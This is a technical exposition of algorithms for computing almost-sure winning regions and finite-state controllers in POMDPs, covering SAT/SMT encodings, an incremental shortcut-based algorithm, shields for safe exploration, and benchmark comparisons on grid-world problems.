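Another constraint requires the controller to choose at least one next memory state for every m, z and a. There are |S| · μ pairs of a state and a memory state, so k = |S| · μ is now large enough for an unsatisfiable formula to rule out every controller with μ memory states.

| | Variables | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | \|S\| · \|A\| + \|S\| · k | \|S\|² · \|A\| · k |
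| μ memory states | \|S\| · μ · k + μ² · \|Z\| · \|A\| | \|S\|² · μ² · \|Z\| · \|A\| · k |

|A| is the number of actions, |Z| is the number of observations, and the entries give only the order of growth. If k grows in proportion to the number of states, the number of variables grows quadratically with the number of states and the number of clauses grows cubically.

The solver can also search for a deterministic controller, which plays exactly one action in each memory state. This requires adding the clause ¬A(m, a) ∨ ¬A(m, a′) for every memory state m and every two different actions a and a′. The paper prints an "exclusive or" between the two variables instead, which would require exactly one action of every pair to be played. This is impossible with three or more actions.

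In these controllers, the action depends only on the memory state, and the observation affects it only through the memory update. Many other authors, including Asadi and colleagues, let the action depend directly on both the memory state and the observation. Their version reduces to the memoryless problem on a larger POMDP, whose states are pairs (s, m) and whose observations are pairs (z, m). If the memory rule isn't fixed, the agent can choose its next memory state as part of its action.

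The two conventions count memory differently. Under the first, a controller with one memory state must play the same set of actions whatever it observes, so an ordinary memoryless strategy can need several memory states, one for each set of actions it uses.

### A controller for the two rooms

Three memory states are enough to win from {L, R} in the two-room example:

| Memory state | Action | Next memory state |
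|---|---|---|
| don't know | look | "in L" after a flash in L, "in R" after a flash in R, otherwise unchanged |
| in L | left | unchanged |
| in R | right | unchanged |

After a flash in L, the controller plays "left" twice. The first takes the agent back to the dark room, as any action would, and the second leads to the goal. The longest shortest path to the goal has three steps, so the solver can find this controller with k = 3. The formula then has 234 variables, not counting the helper variables added by the translation into clauses. With k = 18, which is large enough to rule out every controller with three memory states, it has 504.

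Two memory states, the initial m₀ and a second state m₁, are too few. The agent may start in either room, so in the dark the controller can only look while it is in m₀. To get out, it has to play "left" or "right" in the dark while it is in m₁. If it plays "left", it must never be in m₁ while the agent is in R, because "left" would lead to the trap. An agent that starts in R is therefore always in m₀ when it is dark, so it looks forever. The same argument with the rooms exchanged rules out "right". Choosing actions at random doesn't help, and neither does letting the action depend on the observation, because both rooms look the same.

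### How far the search went in 2016

Chatterjee and colleagues published their experiments in March 2016. They compared the SAT solver Minisat with an explicit solver, which builds the model of supports and searches its graph. Each run had a limit of 30 minutes on a 3.5 GHz processor. The three families of test problems were variants of well-known ones:

- In Hallway, the robot that sees only the walls next to it can go forward, turn left or turn right, and any of these may fail.
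- In Escape, a robot must avoid a randomly moving pursuer forever. It sees the pursuer only on adjacent cells.
- In RockSample, a rover on a 3 × 3 grid must collect two samples of good rocks. Sampling a bad rock destroys the rover, and it learns which kind a rock is only by visiting it.

The table gives the time the solvers needed to find a winning strategy with two memory states for Hallway and RockSample and five for Escape.

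| Problem | States | Explicit solver | Minisat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway, 11 × 8 | 3,573 | 128.9 s | 0.6 s |
| Hallway, 11 × 9 | 4,189 | over 30 min | 0.9 s |
| Hallway, 29 × 20 | 39,273 | over 30 min | 1,157.1 s |
| Hallway, 31 × 22 | 47,581 | over 30 min | over 30 min |
| Escape, 4 × 4 | 259 | 0.9 s | 1.0 s |
| Escape, 9 × 9 | 6,564 | 688.6 s | 60.2 s |
| Escape, 12 × 12 | 20,739 | over 30 min | 505.1 s |
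| RockSample, 8 rocks | 11,367 | 50.6 s | 4.6 s |
| RockSample, 9 rocks | 25,173 | 197.3 s | 79.1 s |

Minisat was about 200 times faster than the explicit solver on the smallest Hallway grid, but only 2.5 times faster on the largest RockSample problem and slightly slower on a small Escape grid. Minisat never used more than 5.6 GB of memory, while the explicit solver was using around 30 GB when it ran out of time.

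Chatterjee and colleagues did not include in these times how long their Python program took to write the formulas, reasoning that this time is polynomial and that a faster program would be easy to write. It may not have been negligible, though, because for the Hallway grid with 39,273 states, the variables P(s, m, j) alone number about 3.6 million.

They also chose k for the Hallway problems by inspection, with values from 14 to 50. For the smallest grid, k = 14 gives about 107,000 variables P(s, m, j), while k = 7,146, which their theorem requires for a proof, would give about 51 million. Someone who doesn't know suitable values of k and μ also has to spend time on failed attempts. The explicit solver needs neither number, and it solves a harder problem because it determines whether any winning policy exists, however much memory the policy uses.

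The unsatisfiable runs are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. For Hallway, Minisat found no controller with one memory state, and Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that no memoryless strategy wins. But a controller with one memory state plays the same set of actions everywhere, so the result doesn't rule out a memoryless strategy that reacts to the walls it sees. Minisat also found no controller with four memory states for Escape, but this doesn't show that the robot has to remember anything, because a strategy that only reacts to the current observation may use five different sets of actions.

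For these runs, Chatterjee and colleagues say they computed a sufficient k from the number of memory states and the diameter of the model's graph, which is the length of its longest shortest path. In general, this k can be too small. Suppose that every cell of a long corridor has its own observation and two actions. "Walk" leads to the next cell, and "leap" leads at random to any cell, the goal or the trap. One leap can reach any other cell or the goal, so the diameter is 1. But a winning strategy can never leap, so the first cell of a corridor with 100 cells is 100 steps from the goal. The diameter may well be enough for Hallway and Escape, but the paper gives no argument for this.

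### Controller synthesis since then

Newer tools mostly search for small controllers that meet a threshold on probability or reward. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) also uses a solver to choose the actions, but replaces the path variables with calls to Storm, the program that Junges and colleagues use for their support MDP. Whenever the solver has fixed some of the choices, Storm checks an agent that can make the remaining ones separately in each state. If even this agent, which has more freedom than a real one, cannot meet the threshold, the solver discards all strategies that share the fixed choices.

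The method can also prove that no strategy of a given form exists, and it can search for a single strategy that works in several environments. In principle, it could handle almost-sure goals with a threshold of one, but it would then compute numerical values that aren't needed, since the answer depends only on the graph. Its strategies play exactly one action per observation, so they would need extra memory for problems like the one with X1 and X2, where a memoryless agent has to randomize its actions.

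Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, start from a planner that samples possible futures and recommends an action for any history. Their program generalises from these recommendations to a finite-state controller, which Storm then checks. If the controller fails, the program looks for a history on which the controller differs from the planner, and uses that history to correct the controller. The goal is to stay safe with a probability above a threshold that is less than one.

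They prove that if any policy exceeds such a threshold, a finite-state controller does too. Their proof relies on the beliefs from which the agent can stay safe with probability one. The probability that an agent stays safe forever without reaching such a belief is zero, so a policy with a 90% chance of staying safe has at least a 90% chance of reaching one. The winning region for an avoid-only rule is therefore useful even to a designer who accepts some risk.

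Zhou and colleagues object to fixing the size of a controller because the quality of the result depends heavily on the size, and no algorithm can compute the smallest size that suffices for an optimal policy. The second objection doesn't apply to almost-sure reachability. A winning policy only has to remember the current support, so a controller never needs more memory states than there are supports. Raising μ step by step up to that number would determine whether a winning policy exists, but even the 8 × 8 Obstacle grid has far too many supports for that.

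Some POMDPs have a much lower limit. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) studies agents that see their state but don't know which of several environments they are in. If an almost-sure winning strategy exists, |Q| · |E| · 2^|E| memory states are enough, where |Q| is the number of visible states and |E| is the number of environments. This limit is exponential only in the number of environments. The two-room example is a problem of this kind because the room never changes. It has five visible states and two environments, so the limit is 40, though three memory states are enough.

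### From a controller to a winning region

A controller found by the solver also provides a winning region. For each memory state m and observation z, the states s for which C(s, m) is true and z(s) = z form a winning support, because the controller wins from each of them when it starts in m. The agent doesn't need to know which of these states it is in.

The three-state controller for the two rooms gives these supports:

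| Memory state | Supports |
|---|---|
| don't know | {L, R} |
| in L | {FL}, {L}, {goal} |
| in R | {FR}, {R}, {goal} |

POMDP states that the strategy reaches in different memory states must not go into the same support, because the union of two winning supports isn't always winning. A memoryless strategy has only one memory state, so all the POMDP states it reaches with the same observation form a single winning support.

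These supports and all their non-empty subsets form a productive region, because the controller's actions lead only to supports in the region and offer a path to the goal from every state.

In this example, the region is maximal because the controller passes through every winning support on its way to the goal. Usually a controller passes through only some of them. If the agent starts at {L} and the solver returns the memoryless strategy "go left in the dark", the region contains only {L} and {goal}, so its shield leaves the learner no choice until it reaches the goal.

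On a larger grid, a controller that crosses along one route leaves out the supports along all other routes. The shield then keeps the learner near that route, even if another would earn more reward. Junges and colleagues object to using a single strategy for safe exploration because the learner may never see important parts of its environment.

A memoryless strategy is especially limiting because it provides only one largest support per observation. Without "look", for example, it can cover {L} or {R} but not both. Nothing in the formula favours strategies that reach more states or play more actions, and the solver stops at the first solution it finds. Finding a larger region requires combining several strategies, so Junges and colleagues call the solver repeatedly.

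## Growing a winning region from small strategies

Junges and colleagues start with the goal states, and each call to the solver looks for a memoryless policy that wins from a support not yet in the region. This policy may switch at any point to one from an earlier call, which they call taking a shortcut. The region grows until the solver finds nothing new.

The algorithm has three versions. The simplest adds the shortcuts to the POMDP itself, and another builds them into the formula. The fastest, which Junges and colleagues used in their experiments, also reduces the solver's work.

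### The basic loop

In the simplest version, a policy "covers" a state s if the variable C(s) from the memoryless formula is true, which means the policy wins from s.

1. Group the REACH states by observation and store each group as a winning support.
2. Write the formula for memoryless strategies, but without an initial support. Instead, require the policy to win from at least one support that no stored support contains.
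3. If the solver finds such a policy, group the states it covers by observation and store each group.
4. Add a shortcut to the POMDP. This is a new action, available in every state, that leads to a REACH state from every state the policy covers and to an AVOID state from all others.
5. Go back to step 2. Stop when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Each group in step 3 is a winning support, like the groups taken from a controller in the previous section.

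To encode the requirement in step 2, the formula adds a variable New(z) for each observation z and requires at least one of these variables to be true. New(z) is true only if, for every stored support X with observation z, the policy covers some state outside X with observation z. If no supports are stored for z yet, one covered state is enough. Since the formula doesn't fix a starting point, the solver can begin with whichever supports are easiest.

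The loop always ends, because each round adds at least one support and there are finitely many.

### The two rooms in three rounds

The algorithm starts with {goal} and could then proceed like this:

| Round | Policy | New supports | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "left" in the dark, anything after a flash | {L}, {FL} | s₁: to the goal from L and FL, to the trap from R and FR |
| 2 | "right" in the dark, anything after a flash | {R}, {FR} | s₂: to the goal from R and FR, to the trap from L and FL |
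| 3 | "look" in the dark, s₁ after a flash in L, s₂ after a flash in R | {L, R} | s₃: to the goal from all four states |
| 4 | none | none | none |

After the second round, the stored supports for "dark" are {L} and {R}. A new support must contain a state outside each of them, so it must be {L, R}, and the solver has to find one policy that works from both rooms. The only safe action in the dark is to look, because each exit and each shortcut leads to the trap from one of the two rooms. After a flash, the observation shows which shortcut is safe.

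No memoryless policy wins from {L, R} in the original POMDP, but in the extended POMDP the agent can take a shortcut from the flash to the goal.

The solver may find the supports in a different order or take more rounds. For example, "left" in the dark wins from L whether or not the policy also covers FL, so the first round may return only {L}.

### Why shortcuts don't change the answer

A support is winning in the extended POMDP exactly when it is winning in the original. New actions can't make a winning support losing, because the agent can ignore them.

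In the other direction, suppose a winning policy in the extended POMDP sometimes takes a shortcut. The shortcut must lead to the goal from every state the agent may be in, or the agent would risk the trap. The stored policy therefore wins from each of these states, so in the original POMDP the agent can switch to it instead of taking the shortcut and reach the goal almost surely. This may take many steps where the shortcut takes one, but almost-sure reachability doesn't limit the number of steps.

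Shortcuts let a memoryless search find policies with memory, because an agent that takes a shortcut must remember that it has switched policies. In the original POMDP, the policy from the third round has three modes: look until there is a flash, follow the first policy, or follow the second. These are the memory states of the controller in the previous section ("don't know", "in L" and "in R"). Searching for that controller directly requires choosing the number of memory states in advance. Shortcuts remove this requirement because each round can add a mode.

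Each shortcut must represent a single policy. Suppose a program merged s₁ and s₂ into one shortcut that leads to the goal from L, FL, R and FR. In the variant where the agent can wait but not look, the agent could take the merged shortcut at {L, R} and appear to win, although it can't tell which exit is safe.

Two lemmas in the paper by Junges and colleagues could mislead a programmer into treating the union of any two winning supports as winning, which is false for {L} and {R} without the lamp. The first lemma is that if some policy wins from support b and another wins from b′, a single policy wins from both. The second is that a policy that wins from both b and b′ also wins from their union. The first holds only if the policy may depend on the starting support, and the second only if the policy depends just on actions and observations. The algorithm avoids the mistake because it combines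 states into one support only if the same solution of the formula covers them.

### Ranks without a limit

In place of the limit k and the variables P(s, j) in the original formula by Chatterjee and colleagues, Junges and colleagues use one real number r(s) per state, its rank. For every state s outside REACH, they require:

C(s) → A(z(s), a) ∧ r(s) > r(s′) for some action a and some successor s′ of s under a

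From every covered state outside REACH, some action the policy plays must have a chance of leading to a state with a lower rank. A path of falling ranks never repeats a state, so it must end in REACH after at most |S| steps. Conversely, if a policy wins, each state it covers can be ranked by the length of the shortest path to the goal under that policy.

For example, suppose the agent starts in L and always looks in the dark. "Look" leads from L to L or FL, and every action leads from FL back to L. The ranks would have to satisfy both r(FL) > r(L) and either r(L) > r(L) or r(L) > r(FL), which is impossible. The solver can therefore reject this policy for paths of any length.

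Plain SAT solvers can't compare numbers, so Junges and colleagues use an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to other kinds of constraints. Comparisons between two variables belong to difference logic, which they found works well in practice. For the Hallway grid with 39,273 states, a formula for two memory states would need 78,546 ranks instead of about 3.6 million variables P(s, m, j).

### Moving the shortcuts into the formula

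The simplest version has two weaknesses. It builds a new formula in every round, and it cannot switch policies between states with the same observation. Suppose cells 1 and 2 have the same observation. In cell 1, "east" leads to cell 2 and "north" to the trap. In cell 2, "north" leads to the goal and "east" to the trap. The first round covers {cell 2} with "north". An agent in cell 1 should then go east and take the shortcut north, but a memoryless policy has to treat both cells alike. Going north is fatal in cell 1 and going east is fatal in cell 2, so the algorithm never finds {cell 1}.

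Junges and colleagues solve both problems by leaving the POMDP unchanged and describing the switch with three kinds of variables:

- F(z): after its next action at observation z, the policy switches to a stored one.
- D(s): the policy may be in state s when it switches.
- I(z): the number of the stored support on which the policy relies if it sees z when it switches.

The main constraints are:

| In words | Formula |
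|---|---|
| If the policy doesn't switch after z(s), it must cover all successors of s. | C(s) ∧ A(z(s), a) ∧ ¬F(z(s)) → C(s′) for each successor s′ under a |
| If it does, it may be in any of these successors when it switches. | C(s) ∧ A(z(s), a) ∧ F(z(s)) → D(s′) for each successor s′ under a |
| It never enters AVOID, with or without a switch. | ¬C(s) ∧ ¬D(s) for each s in AVOID |
| A switch needs a stored support. | D(s) → I(z(s)) is at least 1 and at most the number of supports stored for z(s) |
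| That support must contain the current state. | D(s) → I(z(s)) ≠ i, if the i-th support stored for z(s) doesn't contain s |
| From every covered state outside REACH, there is a path of falling ranks or a switch. | C(s) → F(z(s)), or A(z(s), a) ∧ r(s) > r(s′) for some a and some successor s′ under a |

The constraints that require an action for every observation and at least one new support stay the same.

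In the example with two cells, the solver can now set A(z, east) and F(z) to true for their common observation z. This makes D(cell 2) true, and I(z) points to the stored support {cell 2}. The resulting policy goes east once and then follows the stored policy, which goes north. Because the resulting policy plays different actions at the same observation before and after the switch, it isn't memoryless.

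For the two rooms, this formula has 48 variables in every round: 15 for actions, six each for C, D and r, and five each for F, I and New. Storing another support adds constraints and widens the range of I(z) but adds no variables.

### One shortcut for each observation

The solver picks one number I(z) for each observation, not for each state, because the agent can't tell states with the same observation apart. In the variant without a lamp, the lobby H is losing because every action there may lead to {L, R}. If the solver could pick the first policy for L and the second for R, it would wrongly declare H winning. With one number for "dark", it can declare H winning only if a stored support contains both L and R, and none does.

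This rule also excludes some good policies. In the original two-room example, an agent at FL knows it will be in L after the next action, and an agent at FR knows it will be in R. But both then observe "dark", for which the formula allows only one stored support. The solver can't use {L} after one flash and {R} after the other, because it doesn't track where the agent came from.

The version with shortcuts in the formula therefore never finds {L, R}. A policy that covers both rooms has to look, and it can't switch right after looking, because it may still be in either dark room. It could switch after leaving FL or after leaving FR, but not after both. If it doesn't switch after leaving FR, then from R it can only move between R and FR, so there is no path of falling ranks. The argument for FL is the same. This version stops after the second round, although the simplest version finds {L, R}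 in the third.

The fastest version allows the policy to switch immediately or after the next action, so it can take a shortcut at FL or FR itself. FL and FR have different observations, so each has its own number, and the solver finds {L, R}. Junges and colleagues introduce immediate switches to make the algorithm converge faster, but in this example the switches also enlarge the final region.

### Reusing the solver's work

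Most of the formula stays the same from one round to the next. The fastest version keeps the constraints on a stack with three layers:

1. The constraints that describe the POMDP lie at the bottom and never change.
2. Above them are the constraints for the stored supports, to which each round adds new ones.
3. On top is the requirement to find something new. The program removes it after each successful round and replaces it with one for the enlarged region.

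An SMT solver can keep what it has learned from the lower layers while the top changes. Chatterjee and colleagues had suggested similar reuse for their formula, in which a larger k extends the paths that the solver has already examined.

One constraint in the table above, the upper limit for I(z), doesn't fit this scheme as written. After one round, the limit may be 1. If it stays on the stack when a second support is added, the solver can never choose number 2. The limit has to move to the top layer or take another form. Junges and colleagues mention "minor technical reformulations" at this point but don't explain them.

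Old constraints also accumulate. In the two rooms, {L} and {R} are no longer needed as separate entries once the region contains {L, R}, but their constraints remain in the formula. The program therefore rebuilds the formula from time to time.

### Extending a policy before storing it

The solver stops at the first policy that covers something new, even if the same policy could win from many more states. In the small maze from the section on belief supports, cells 1 to 5 form a corridor at the top. Cells 6, 7 and 8, which look alike, lie below cells 1, 3 and 5. Among these three, going south is right only in cell 7.

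The first policy goes to cell 3 and then south twice, and it covers cell 7 and the whole corridor. Cells 2 and 4 look alike, so the policy moves east or west at random in them until it reaches cell 3. The second policy covers {6, 8} by going north and taking a shortcut from cell 1 or 5.

"North" also works from cell 7, because it leads to cell 3, which the first policy covers. The agent can therefore win from {6, 7, 8} without knowing which of these cells it is in. If the program stored {6, 8} immediately, it might need another round to reach {6, 7, 8}.

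The fastest version instead fixes the actions that the policy plays at observations with a new support. It then uses the solver to find more states that win with these actions, and the solver may still add others. The program repeats this until it finds no further extension, and only then updates the region. In the maze, "north" stays fixed, the solver adds cell 7, and the program stores {6, 7, 8} in one update.

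### Checks that need no solver

Between rounds, the program reduces the number of solver calls by running three polynomial-time checks on the transition graph.

- It looks for states from which every policy risks entering AVOID, even a policy that sees the state. No support that contains such a state is winning, so the program turns these states into dead ends.
- It looks for states from which every policy reaches the goal almost surely. The agent can't do anything wrong there, so these states count as REACH.
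- It looks for observations at which the agent wins no matter which state it is in. For each observation z, it takes the support of all states with that observation. If the region contains every successor of this support under some action, the program adds the support, and all its states count as REACH from then on.

The program repeats these checks until they yield nothing new. In the two rooms, the third check adds FL once the region contains {L}, because every action leads from FL to {L}. It likewise adds FR once the region contains {R}. Both flash states then count as goals, and a policy that looks in the dark wins from {L, R} without any shortcut.

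The third check must consider the successors of the whole support. Suppose two lobbies look alike, one leading to L and the other to R, and there is no lamp. The agent wins from either lobby if it knows which one it is in, but otherwise it ends up with support {L, R} and loses. The paper's printed condition tests each state separately and would accept the support containing both lobbies, so a program shouldn't follow it literally.

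### A valid region after every round

After every round, the region is both winning and productive. Junges and colleagues prove this by induction for the version with shortcuts in the formula. At the start, the region contains only supports made up of REACH states, which are trivially winning.

Adding the supports of a new policy to a winning and productive region keeps it winning and productive. Every action the policy plays leads either to states it also covers or, after a switch, to a stored support, so all successors of the new supports lie in the enlarged region. From each covered state, a path of falling ranks leads to a REACH state or to a switch, after which the stored support provides the rest of the path. Each state in each support thus has a path to the goal along which the agent never risks leaving the region, so the enlarged region is productive. It contains no AVOID states,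 so it is also winning, by the earlier argument about minimum probabilities.

A designer can therefore stop the algorithm after any round and build a valid shield from the region so far. After the first round in the two-room example, the region contains {L}, {FL} and {goal}. If the agent starts in L and knows it, the shield already allows "look" and "left". Later rounds only add supports, so they never take away an action that the largest shield allows.

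The elimination algorithm has no such guarantee if it stops early. In the lobby variant, its set still contains the losing support {H} after the first round.

The region is useful only if it contains the support from which the agent starts. Junges and colleagues therefore describe a variant that begins each round by using the solver to look for a policy that covers the initial states, and stops when it finds one. Its first call closely resembles the search for a single memoryless strategy. The variant needs less work but usually ends with a much smaller region than the full algorithm.

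With an avoid-only rule, there may be no REACH states to start from. The designer can drop the ranks from the formula, since such a rule only needs a deadlock-free region. In the two-room example, the first round then finds the policy "always look", which covers all four states outside the goal and the trap.

### Why the growth can stop too early

When the solver finds no more policies, this proves only that no memoryless policy with the allowed shortcuts covers a new support, so a support outside the final region may still be winning.

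A small example, worked out here, defeats all three versions. States Y₁ and Y₂ look the same:

| State | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Y₁ | goal or Y₂, with equal probability | trap |
| Y₂ | trap | goal or Y₁, with equal probability |

An agent that knows it is in Y₁ can alternate between a and b, starting with a. Each step has an even chance of reaching the goal and no risk of reaching the trap, so {Y₁} and {Y₂} are both winning.

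The algorithm starts with {goal}. To cover Y₁, a policy has to play action a, which may lead to Y₂. The policy can't play a again there, because a is fatal in Y₂, and it can't take a shortcut, because {Y₂} isn't in the region yet. For the same reason, the algorithm would need {Y₁} before it could add {Y₂}, so it stops with {goal} alone.

The elimination algorithm begins with both supports in its set. It never removes either, because each has a path to the goal and has an allowed action as long as the other is in the set. The incremental algorithm grows its region from below, and neither support can be added first because each depends on the other. It therefore computes a least fixpoint instead of the greatest one.

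Junges and colleagues accept this limitation because growing the winning region from below lets the solver find simple strategies early, whereas ruling out a support requires showing that none of the doubly exponentially many policies wins from it.

Adding memory to the model can make the incremental algorithm complete. The program then searches the enlarged POMDP from the previous section, which pairs each state with one of μ memory states. In the example, two memory states are enough. A memoryless policy on the enlarged model plays a in memory state 1 and b in memory state 2, switching memory states after each action. The solver finds this policy in the first round.

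With μ memory states, the model has μ times as many states and, if the agent can choose its next memory state freely, μ² times as many transitions. The 8 × 8 Obstacle grid has 421 transitions, so it would have 1,684 with two memory states and about 108,000 with 16. Guaranteeing that the final region is maximal may require as many memory states as there are supports, which brings back the exponential blow-up.

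Even a small model can need a lot of memory. In the 13-state POMDP with loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the agent has to count to 30 before it can safely try for the goal. The algorithm immediately covers the support from which the agent can try. It can't add the support one step earlier, because the agent may land at the start from there, and it can't add the start, because a policy from the start has to count nearly to 30. Without about 30 memory states, the region stops growing there.

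Such cases may be rare in practice, since the regions that Junges and colleagues computed without added memory matched those from their decision-diagram method. But that method finished on only three of the twelve test problems, so the evidence is limited.

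## Running time and permissiveness on the same test problems

Junges and colleagues (2021) compared three methods on the same twelve problems: their incremental algorithm, the "one-shot" search for a single small strategy, and decision diagrams. Each run used one core of a MacBook Pro, with limits of 6 GB of memory and 15 minutes.

### The six grid worlds

The twelve problems are six worlds in two sizes each. N is the width of the grid, R is how far the agent can see, and E is the capacity of its battery.

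- **Rocks(N):** The agent has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone without ever collecting a dangerous one. There are two rocks, and it learns for certain which kind a rock is only by sampling it from a neighbouring cell.
- **Refuel(N, E):** A rover travels from one corner to the opposite one, past an obstacle on the diagonal. Every move costs energy, which it can top up at recharging stations. It gets only noisy information about its position and its battery.
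- **Evade(N, R):** A robot has to reach a destination while a faster agent chases it. It can scan the whole grid instead of moving, and one safe area is closed to the pursuer.
- **Avoid(N, R):** A robot has to keep its distance from patrols. It knows their routes but not their exact speed.
- **Intercept(N, R):** A robot has to meet another agent before that agent leaves through one of two exits. It also sees a corridor in the middle of the grid.
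- **Obstacle(N):** A robot has to find the exit of a grid with traps. Its starting position and its movements are uncertain, and it notices only traps and the exit.

### Running times

All times are in seconds. "Over 900" means that the run hit the time limit, and "memory" means that it needed more than 6 GB.

| Problem | States | Supports | Incremental, to the end | Incremental, first policy | One-shot, tuned | One-shot, fixed | Decision diagrams |
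|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | over 900 | 400 |
| Rocks(6) | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | over 900 | over 900 | over 900 |
| Refuel(6, 8) | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 219 |
| Refuel(7, 7) | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | under 1 | 37 | memory |
| Evade(6, 2) | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | over 900 | over 900 |
| Evade(7, 2) | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | over 900 | over 900 |
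| Avoid(6, 3) | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | over 900 | over 900 |
| Avoid(7, 4) | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | over 900 | over 900 |
| Intercept(7, 1) | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 | 11 | 8 | 28 | over 900 |
| Intercept(7, 2) | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 86 | 2 | 1 | 18 | over 900 |
| Obstacle(6) | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 | under 1 | 1 | no policy | 6 |
| Obstacle(8) | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 | under 1 | 195 | no policy | memory |

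"To the end" means the incremental algorithm ran until the solver found nothing new. "First policy" means it stopped once it had a policy that wins from the start.

The one-shot method requires choosing the number of memory states and a limit k on the path length. For the tuned runs, Junges and colleagues searched by hand for the smallest memory that works on each problem, and then for the smallest k in steps of five. The table does not include the time for this search. For the fixed runs, they used two memory states and k = 30 on every problem.

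The incremental method finished all twelve problems. The decision-diagram method finished three, and the incremental method took at most a third as long on each of those. The one-shot method finished eleven problems with tuned settings and four with fixed ones. It could not find a policy with two memory states for Obstacle because the smaller grid needs six and the larger grid needs five.

The one-shot method finds only one policy, which is easier than finding a whole region, so its times should be compared with the "first policy" column. The incremental method was faster than the tuned one-shot method on six problems and equally fast on Refuel(6, 8). The one-shot method was faster on Refuel(7, 7) and on both versions of Evade and Intercept. It took a quarter of the incremental method's time on Evade(6, 2), but 195 seconds on Obstacle(8), where the incremental method took less than one.

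These results fit how much memory each problem requires. In Evade, a memoryless policy wins from the start, so combining several policies doesn't help, and the incremental method just has a larger formula to solve. In Obstacle(8), the one-shot method has to search for a controller with five memory states at once, while the incremental method builds its policy in twelve rounds of easy searches.

On Evade(7, 2), the incremental method took 576 seconds to find its first policy, using one solver call. The full run took 613 seconds and made 1,129 calls. It doesn't have to begin at the agent's starting position, so the solver can add the easy supports first. A designer who wants a shield for this problem would therefore save only 37 seconds by stopping at the first policy.

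### How much the settings matter

The one-shot method is very sensitive to its settings. For Evade(7, 2) and Avoid(6, 3), the tuned and fixed runs both use k = 30 and differ only in whether the controller has one memory state or two. The second memory state raised the time from 270 seconds for Evade and 22 seconds for Avoid to more than 900 seconds for both. For Refuel(7, 7), both runs use two memory states, and increasing k from 15 to 30 raised the time from under one second to 37 seconds.

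Junges and colleagues call the tuned runs unrealistic because someone with a new problem doesn't know the right settings. That is fair if the user has a single core. With many cores, the user could try dozens of settings in parallel, stop at the first success, and come close to the tuned times.

The comparison also depends on who wrote the programs. Junges, Jansen and Seshia implemented all three methods themselves on top of the model checker Storm and used the SMT solver Z3 for both searches. They gave the one-shot method the same graph checks as their own, which helps it. But Chatterjee and colleagues designed that method for a plain SAT solver and used Minisat, which the comparison doesn't test on these twelve problems.

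### What makes a problem slow

The number of supports is a poor predictor of the incremental method's running time. The method took three seconds on Refuel(7, 7), which has 7.4 × 10¹⁹ supports, and 142 seconds on Evade(6, 2), which has about 10⁸. The solver works on a formula about states and transitions, and Evade(6, 2) has 28,866 transitions, compared with 1,545 for Refuel(7, 7).

Running time also depends on the number of solver calls. Rocks(6) and Avoid(7, 4) took almost the same time, 753 and 745 seconds. Rocks(6) is a small model, but it needed 284 rounds and 13,650 calls, at about 0.06 seconds each. Avoid(7, 4) has 16 times as many states and needed only four rounds and 1,027 calls, but each call took about 0.7 seconds.

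Both runs came close to the limit of 900 seconds, so a slightly larger grid might not have finished. The larger version of Evade had 1.9 times as many states as the smaller one and took 4.3 times as long. The larger version of Rocks had 2.5 times as many states and took 40 times as long. Two sizes per world are too few to tell how the time grows for larger ones.

Decision diagrams, by contrast, took six seconds on Obstacle(6), which has about a billion supports, and 400 seconds on Rocks(4), which has only 350,000. One likely reason is the number of observations, which is 4 in Obstacle and 65 in Rocks(4). The description that Storm receives can grow with the square of this number. Evade(6, 2) has 2,202 observations, so there are up to 4.8 million pairs of observations for each action. The description stays short for Refuel(7, 7) and Obstacle(8), where the diagrams themselves probably used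 up the memory.

A simple program that lists supports one by one might have handled the 350,000 supports of Rocks(4) in less than 400 seconds. Chatterjee and colleagues had used such a program as their baseline, but the comparison doesn't include one. The result that decision diagrams finish three of twelve therefore applies to one exact method and doesn't show how exact methods perform in general.

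### How much the region grows after the first policy

A shield built from the first policy would be cheap, but its region is much smaller than the final one:

| Problem | Supports in the region at the first policy | Supports in the final region | Final region as a share of all supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks(4) | 4.4 × 10⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁵ | about 100% |
| Rocks(6) | 1.8 × 10¹³ | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | about 100% |
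| Refuel(6, 8) | 8.4 × 10⁶ | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.02% |
| Refuel(7, 7) | 3.7 × 10⁴ | 2.1 × 10⁸ | under 0.001% |
| Evade(6, 2) | 5.0 × 10⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁸ | about 90% |
| Evade(7, 2) | 1.0 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | about 95% |
| Avoid(6, 3) | 3.7 × 10⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 100% |
| Avoid(7, 4) | 6.9 × 10¹⁰ | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | about 100% |
| Intercept(7, 1) | 6.2 × 10³ | 9.2 × 10⁴ | under 0.001% |
| Intercept(7, 2) | 2.1 × 10³ | 2.9 × 10⁴ | about 0.001% |
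| Obstacle(6) | 4.1 × 10⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁷ | 4% |
| Obstacle(8) | 4.5 × 10⁹ | 3.8 × 10¹⁴ | 0.1% |

After the first policy, the winning region grew by a factor of about 84,000 in Obstacle(8) and three billion in Avoid(6, 3), but only by factors of two and four in Evade. Junges and colleagues conclude that the full run is worth the extra time if the region will be used as a shield.

These factors exaggerate the difference, because every subset of a winning support also counts as winning, and each additional state doubles the number of subsets. The 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports of Rocks(6) are almost exactly 2⁸⁶, the number that 86 states sharing a single observation would produce. The region at the first policy has about 2⁴⁴ supports. The largest winning support may therefore have roughly doubled, from 44 to 86 states, while the number of supports grew by a factor of four trillion.

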